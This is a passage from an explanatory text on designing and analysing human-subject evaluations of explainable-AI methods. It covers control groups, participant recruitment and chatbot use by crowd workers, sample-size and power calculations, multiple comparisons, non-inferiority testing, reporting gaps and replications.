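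Researchers can test an LLM judge with explanations they know to be false, which serve the same purpose as a leakage baseline. They should not use a judge to rate faithfulness if it can't distinguish real attribution scores from shuffled ones, however closely its ratings correlate with human ratings.

These checks can reveal a bad simulation, but they can't show that a simulation matches people, because the errors in the ranking condition are differences from human scores. A pilot study with people supplies those scores for at least a few explanations. Suppose a simulation puts explanation A 12 points ahead of B, and a pilot finds a gap of about 3. The order may be right, but the researchers now know that simulated gaps of a few points between their other candidates mean very little, and that the full study must be large enough to detect a small effect.

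A pilot also tests what the simulation leaves out. In the reliance study, Kenny and colleagues gave their simulated participants LIME's scores as numbers in the text. People usually see such scores as a chart or as coloured highlights. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some participants apparently never understood what the heatmap was for. People also skip explanations, get tired, and take longer over some displays than others.

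Kenny and colleagues suggest running the pilot on the explanations that the simulation ranks highest. That is efficient, but the pilot would miss any good explanation that the simulation wrongly ranked near the bottom. To check for this, a researcher with ten candidates could test the top two, one ranked near the bottom, and a control condition with no explanation. If people do as well with the low-ranked explanation as with the top two, the simulated ranking can't be used to discard the other seven.

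## What makes the conclusion of a human study hold?

Suppose simulations and a small pilot have narrowed the methods for explaining the wolf classifier to Grad-CAM and a new method that shows typical image crops of whatever the network has detected. The new method's developers now plan a full study with people, hoping to show that theirs is better. The credibility of the result depends partly on decisions they make before the first participant arrives.

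### The claim

No experiment could refute the claim "our method makes the classifier explainable", because it doesn't specify what anyone should be able to do. A testable claim would be that biologists who have studied 20 photos with the new explanations predict the classifier's output on new wildlife photos more accurately than biologists who have studied the same photos with Grad-CAM. This claim specifies the people, the task, the kind of photo and the rival method.

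Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral (2023), in *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI*, want researchers to state the explanation's goal and their hypothesis first. They list nine possible goals, and the choice of goal can determine whether a result counts as a success. Explanations that lead people to accept more of an AI's wrong advice are persuasive but not effective, because effective explanations help people make good decisions.

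The developers also need to decide which part of their system they are testing. Grad-CAM draws a heatmap and the new method shows crops, so if the new method scores higher, its algorithm may be better or people may find crops easier to read. To attribute the result to the algorithm, the developers would have to present both methods' output in the same format. Sokol and Vogt attribute many contradictory findings about explanations to slight differences in procedure and to neglect of the setting in which people use the explanations.

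### The control groups

A comparison with Grad-CAM can't show whether either method helps, so the study also needs a group that sees only the photos and the classifier's outputs. If participants made their own decisions with the classifier's advice, the developers would also need a group with no AI. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who had no AI, people who saw an AI's prediction, and people who saw the prediction with an explanation. The prediction tended to make decisions more accurate, but the study found no conclusive evidence that the explanation had a meaningful effect.

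Clinical studies of explanations often lack a group that sees the AI's prediction without an explanation. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. Sixteen had no comparison at all. Fourteen compared professionals who had an AI with explanations to professionals working alone, which mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the advice. The review's breakdown of outcomes lists only two studies that compared an AI with explanations to an AI without them.

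A control group is also of little use if the alternative is deliberately poor. Suh and colleagues found that many papers asked participants to choose between the authors' explanations and clearly worse ones, with grammatical errors or logical flaws. Winning such a comparison shows only that people prefer competent text to bad text. In the wolf study, the developers should choose the best settings and display for Grad-CAM as carefully as they do for their own method.

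### Who takes part

Suh and colleagues also found that many papers recruited college students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts, and that several relied on only two or three experts. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise or relationship to the authors. In one of the clinical studies, the professionals received co-authorship as a reward, which gave them a stake in a publishable result. Babakov and colleagues warn of a similar bias when a method's developers interview people about only that method.

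Lay participants are suitable if the claim is about lay people or a skill that does not depend on expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, and recommends repeating studies with other groups. It also recommends reporting what participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis, using more objective evidence than self-ratings. For example, the wolf study's developers could have participants label ten photos without help before the experiment starts.

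A newer problem with online recruitment is that participants may paste the questions into a chatbot, leaving researchers with simulated participants without knowing it. The most recent measurements come from Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, who recruited 250 people for a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people in the basic version of the survey on Prolific, and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

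These figures are estimates, because nobody knows for certain who used AI. The Prolific sample is small, so the true share there could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, but sampling error can't explain the wide gap between the two platforms. The share on Prolific may also have risen since, because AI agents that can fill in a whole survey were not yet widely available then.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from AI. Most of the 44 had expected this, and most had taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. Six of them kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently.

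Some common signs of AI use are unreliable. Of the 44 researchers, 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. The people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others (a median of about 10 minutes against 6), but the difference was not statistically significant. Chatbots also easily pass the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree". Unusual open questions, such as whom people would like to have dinner with, worked better. Of the 46 people flagged across four versions of the survey, 16 named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153. Real people more often chose a friend or relative.

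Preventing AI use is harder than detecting it. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, and none were flagged for using it. Four of 50 were flagged without that request, but the difference could easily be chance. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

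Most tests of explanations collect clicks instead of free text, so these rates may not apply to them directly. An explainability study can still include one or two open questions as a check, but the researchers should decide beforehand whom to exclude. In Truss and colleagues' experiment on texts that describe charts, only 75 of 128 participants passed both attention checks and a question about honesty. The researchers had registered in advance that the main analysis would include all 128. Without that commitment, they could have chosen whichever sample gave the better result.

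Checks used to exclude participants should come before they see any explanations. If a confusing explanation makes less patient people fail a later check, excluding them leaves the group that saw it unusually patient, and the explanation will look better than it is.

### Which cases people see

The photos are a sample too. The developers want to make a claim about wildlife photos in general, but participants will see only a few, and an explanation may help much more with some photos than with others.

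Suppose the new method's advantage over Grad-CAM averages 5 percentage points but varies between photos with a standard deviation of 10 points. If everyone sees the same four photos, the choice of photos alone gives the estimated advantage a standard error of 10/√4, or 5 points. Another four photos might easily show no advantage. Recruiting a thousand more people would not reduce this standard error, but using 100 photos would reduce it to 1 point.

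That calculation assumes the researchers draw the photos at random. If they pick photos for which their explanations look convincing, the result applies only to those photos, whatever the sample size.

Cases where the AI is wrong are usually the scarcest. The Dagstuhl design for correcting a tumour classifier includes only three. If every expert sees the same three, any conclusion about catching errors rests on three images. The researchers could instead collect 60 misclassified images and show each expert three chosen at random.

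Researchers sometimes choose to test only a narrow range of cases. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes two experiments in which people looked for faults in images of chocolate moulds. The second used uniform lighting and only the most difficult type of fault, so that every image would be about equally hard. This makes it easier to see how people respond to a misplaced highlight, but the results apply only to hard faults in uniform light.

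### How many people

Before recruiting anyone, the developers can calculate how many people they need. They have to choose the smallest gain in accuracy worth detecting, $\delta$, and estimate how much accuracy varies between people, $\sigma$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a two-sided test at the 5% level, they need

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. For a gain of 5 points and a standard deviation of 15 points, $n$ is about 142.

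With only 20 people per group, the study would have an 18% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, because the observed gain would have to exceed 9 points to be significant. A small study that finds such an effect will therefore greatly exaggerate it.

The numbers fall if everyone tries both methods, because each person then serves as their own comparison. If $r$ is the correlation between a person's two scores, the total number of people needed is

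$$N = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2\,(1-r)}{\delta^2}$$

The table assumes a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of .5.

| True gain | Separate groups | Everyone tries both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 per group | 18 in total |
| 5 points | 142 per group | 71 in total |
| 2.5 points | 566 per group | 283 in total |

Within-person designs need fewer participants, which explains why they are the norm in the clinical studies, where participants are scarce. But most of these studies had ten or fewer. Under the same assumptions, and allowing for the extra uncertainty in so small a sample, a study in which ten clinicians each try both methods could reliably detect only a gain of at least about 15 points.

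Within-person designs are also vulnerable to carry-over. A biologist who learns from the crops that the classifier relies on snow will still know it when the Grad-CAM maps appear. Showing the methods in random order spreads this effect over both but doesn't remove it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, each participant saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from more correct ones.

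*CoAX* (2026) describes a partial solution. Participants took part in two sessions with different kinds of explanation or none. The researchers never put the condition without explanations second, so nobody entered it having already learned from explanations. However, everyone without explanations was therefore in a first session, while some people with explanations had already practised. This difference in practice matters less in a study meant to discover how people reason than in one that compares their accuracy.

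Truss and colleagues randomised whether participants first rated the charts with or without the added texts. They also analysed the first half of the experiment separately, before anyone had switched conditions. In that half, the texts still raised people's sense of understanding, but the researchers couldn't detect an effect on trust. The effect on trust in the full data may therefore depend partly on people having seen both versions. But the first half contains much less information, so the failure to detect an effect there doesn't show that it is absent.

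Clinicians who diagnose the same patients with and without explanations may also stick to their first answer. Babakov and colleagues recommend a break between sessions, or different patients in each.

All these calculations assume that participants do the task themselves. If 8% of them use a chatbot whose answers don't depend on which explanation is shown, a gain of 5 points shrinks to 4.6, and the study with separate groups needs 168 people per group instead of 142. If 83.7% did, the gain would be 0.8 points and the study would need more than 5,000 people per group. AI use could also make the gain look larger than it is, because explanations sometimes help language models more than they help people.

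*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and 2022. According to the summary in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), most did not justify their sample size, and most generalized beyond the people they had tested. Interview studies can reasonably be small, since a dozen conversations may reveal an unexpected misunderstanding, but they can't show how common it is.

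### Answers are not people

Researchers can collect many answers from a few people, but those answers are not independent. Someone who has misunderstood the heatmap will probably misread it on every photo. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this as the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. If $n$ people each answer $m$ questions, their answers contain about as much information as

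$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty people who each judge 50 photos give 1,000 answers. With an intraclass correlation of .1, these are worth 1,000 / 5.9, or about 170 independent answers. If the group is right 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 7 points, not the 3 points that a calculation with 1,000 answers would give.

Doubling the number of photos per person to 100 would raise the effective number only to 183, while doubling the number of people would raise it to 339. This formula applies when researchers compare different groups of people. In a within-person comparison, stable differences between people largely cancel out.

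A mixed-effects model allows for both people and photos being samples. For the answer of person $i$ to photo $j$, it can take the form

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M_i + u_i + w_j + v_j M_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if the person saw the new method and 0 if the person saw Grad-CAM. The number the developers want is $\beta_1$, the average advantage of the new method. The model treats $u_i$ (how good the person is), $w_j$ (how easy the photo is) and $v_j$ (how much more or less the new method helps with that photo) as random draws from wider populations. The rest, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is noise. For right-or-wrong answers, researchers usually use a version that predicts the odds of a right answer.

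If $n$ people per group all see the same $m$ photos, the standard error of the estimated advantage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nm}}$$

Adding people reduces the first and third terms, but only adding photos reduces the second. A model that leaves out $v_j$ omits the second term, so the developers could get a tiny p-value from four photos and a thousand people.

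Truss and colleagues treated their participants as a sample but their seven charts as fixed, which is correct for a conclusion about those charts. The texts raised perceived understanding for all seven, which is some evidence that they would also help with similar charts. If the texts were equally likely to help or harm on a random chart, seven results in the same direction would occur only 1.6% of the time. But the researchers chose the charts from published sources instead of drawing them at random. The study also can't support claims about a particular explainability method, because LIME, for example, appeared only in a chart about heart attacks.

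### Many comparisons, and a plan made beforehand

The Dagstuhl design for intensive care nurses has three groups, which makes three pairs to compare. If the researchers compare each pair on performance, reliance, understanding, trust and satisfaction, they make 15 comparisons. Even if the explanations have no effect on anything, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 independent comparisons at the 5% level is

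$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

The real figure would be somewhat lower, since the comparisons share participants and people who trust an AI also tend to be satisfied with it.

The simplest protection is to name one main outcome in advance. Otherwise, researchers can apply a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so each p-value here would have to be below .0033. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Truss and colleagues used for their secondary analyses, is less strict. Researchers sort the p-values, compare the smallest with .0033, the second with .0067, the third with .01, and so on, then accept every result up to the last one that passes. If the three smallest are .001, .004 and .009 and the rest are above .05, researchers would accept one result under Bonferroni and three under Benjamini-Hochberg. With Benjamini-Hochberg, they accept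 that some of their findings may be false, but limit the expected share to 5%.

Neither correction helps if readers don't know how many comparisons the researchers tried. Preregistration addresses this by having researchers deposit a dated document, before they collect data, with their hypotheses, outcomes, sample size, rules for excluding people and planned analysis. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results came from the plan. None of the 42 clinical studies was preregistered. Preregistration doesn't fix a bad design, however. A comparison with a deliberately poor explanation is uninformative even if it was preregistered.

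Another mistake is to compare two methods by whether each beat the control group significantly. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations that gave either a single changed value or a range of values. Only the ranges significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with the control group, while the single values showed a similar but non-significant trend. This alone doesn't show that ranges increase reliance more than single values do. Suppose ranges raised reliance by 6 points and single values by 4, with a standard error of 2.5 for the difference between any two groups. The first result is significant (p = .02) and the second is not (p = .11), but the 2-point difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = .42).

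### Showing that a difference is small

Sometimes researchers want to show that two methods are about equally good. If a new method ran ten times faster than Grad-CAM, its developers might be content to show that people do no worse with it. A test that finds no significant difference can't establish this, because a small study will usually miss a real difference.

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared explanations given as graphics, rules and ordinary language. Among 213 people, trust did not differ significantly between the formats (p = .26). But the study could have missed a modest difference, because with about 71 people per format, the margin of error for the difference between two formats is about a third of a standard deviation. The result therefore doesn't justify the title's claim that format does not matter.

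In a non-inferiority test, researchers start from the assumption that the new method is unacceptably worse and need evidence to reject it. They first decide the largest loss they would accept, for example 5 points. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and call the new method non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above −5. Suppose that people's predictions score 1 point lower on average with the new method, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. With 100 people per group, the interval runs from −5.2 to 3.2, so the difference is far from significant, but the researchers cannot rule out a loss of more than 5 points. With 300 per group, the interval runs from −3.4 to 1.4, and they can.

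If the two methods are equally good, the developers need about 142 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 5 points, the same number they would need to detect a 5-point gain. An equivalence test requires the interval to stay within the margin on both sides, so it also rules out an important advantage.

The margin has to depend on the application, because a loss of 5 points may be acceptable in a survey of wolves but not in cancer screening. It also has to be fixed before data collection, because a developer who picks it afterwards can always choose one wide enough to pass.

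### What reports leave out

Of the 128 papers with human studies that Suh and colleagues identified, 13 did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Without knowing the number of participants, readers can't judge whether a result might be due to chance.

The 42 clinical studies usually reported the number of participants and showed what the explanations looked like. But 38 did not discuss payment, 29 did not make clear where the study took place, and at least eight did not make clear how many cases each person saw. Twenty-four asked participants only for opinions, not for decisions about patients.

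Researchers ran no statistical test in 29 of the 42 studies. Babakov and colleagues suggest that this leads to overly optimistic conclusions, and observe that studies without tests reported positive effects more often (15 of 28, against 6 of 13 with tests). The numbers are too small to support that comparison, since one more positive study among those with tests would have made the shares almost equal. A more serious problem is that 15 of the 21 studies reporting a benefit included no test of whether it could be due to chance.

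*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found similar gaps outside medicine, including missing details about participants and unspecified measures, and called for standard reporting guidelines. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) asks researchers to report how many people were in each group, how they recruited and paid them, exactly what each group saw, which version of a statistical test they used and how they checked its assumptions. Researchers should also report how they chose the cases and which direction of each scale is better. One sentence about the scale would have made clear whether high trust scores in Liedeker and colleagues' study meant that participants liked or disliked the counterfactual explanations.

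Public data would let others check such points. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins estimates that fewer than 10% of the papers Collins has read on the subject have data in an open repository. This figure is one blogger's impression rather than a systematic count.

### Replications

A result that holds up in a new study with new participants deserves more confidence than one that rests on a single p-value, but few researchers have tried to replicate studies of explanations. Stumpf and colleagues report that the computer scientist Nava Tintarev described a series of such replications at Dagstuhl. The replications concerned software that recommends something to a group, such as a restaurant for several friends. The software can combine the friends' ratings in different ways, for example by choosing the place with the highest total or by avoiding any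 place that one of them hates. The friends can learn from an explanation which rule the software used.

An earlier study concluded that some of these explanations made recommendations seem fairer and more satisfying. But each explanation came with its own rule, so people may have been responding to the rule. The first replication, with 399 people, added a group that saw recommendations without explanations. The rules still affected people's ratings, but the explanations added nothing. A second study, with 288 people and more complicated groups of friends, had the same result.

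Participants in the original study rated how much the explanation helped, while those in the replication rated the recommendation itself. People may find an explanation helpful without liking the restaurant any better. The lack of an observed effect in the replication also does not rule out a small benefit.

Explanations might also improve understanding without changing people's ratings. *With friends like these, who needs explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured both perceived and actual understanding of the recommendations. More detailed explanations improved neither, whether they used text alone or combined it with other formats, but the choice of rule affected both. Across this series of studies, then, only the effect of the rule has held up, not the benefit of explaining it.

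Researchers who repeated their own experiments have had more success. Truss and colleagues found similar effects in an earlier sample of 63 people, with texts written by an older model. Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated their experiments with photos of meals. Such repeats make chance a less likely explanation, but they keep most of the original materials, so a flaw in them could produce the same misleading result twice.

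The evidence on whether counterfactual explanations increase trust is mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* cites two studies that found an increase and two that could not confirm it. In its own experiment, the benefit of showing ranges disappeared when the researchers hid important features from participants. If such a small change to the task can remove an effect, differences between tasks may explain some of the conflicting results.

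### Designs that others can reuse

Shared designs would make it easier to tell a failed replication from a different experiment. The Dagstuhl group's designs for tumour images and intensive care specify the comparison groups but leave other choices open. The design for nurses, for instance, gives the number of decisions only as "X", and whoever uses it must work out how many nurses and decisions the study needs.

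The group's third design would test whether explanations help people judge if an AI that vets job applicants is fair. The participants would be applicants, hiring managers, job centre staff and watchdogs such as unions. Each would see one version of the screen and then answer a questionnaire. The group suggests that online workers could play applicants, but doubts that they could properly stand in for hiring managers.

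The study would use six versions of the screen, combining three types of explanation with two options for a second factor, which the published design doesn't name. A good choice would be whether the AI is actually fair. If every participant judged the same AI, the researchers could not tell whether an explanation helps people recognise unfairness or makes any system look fair.
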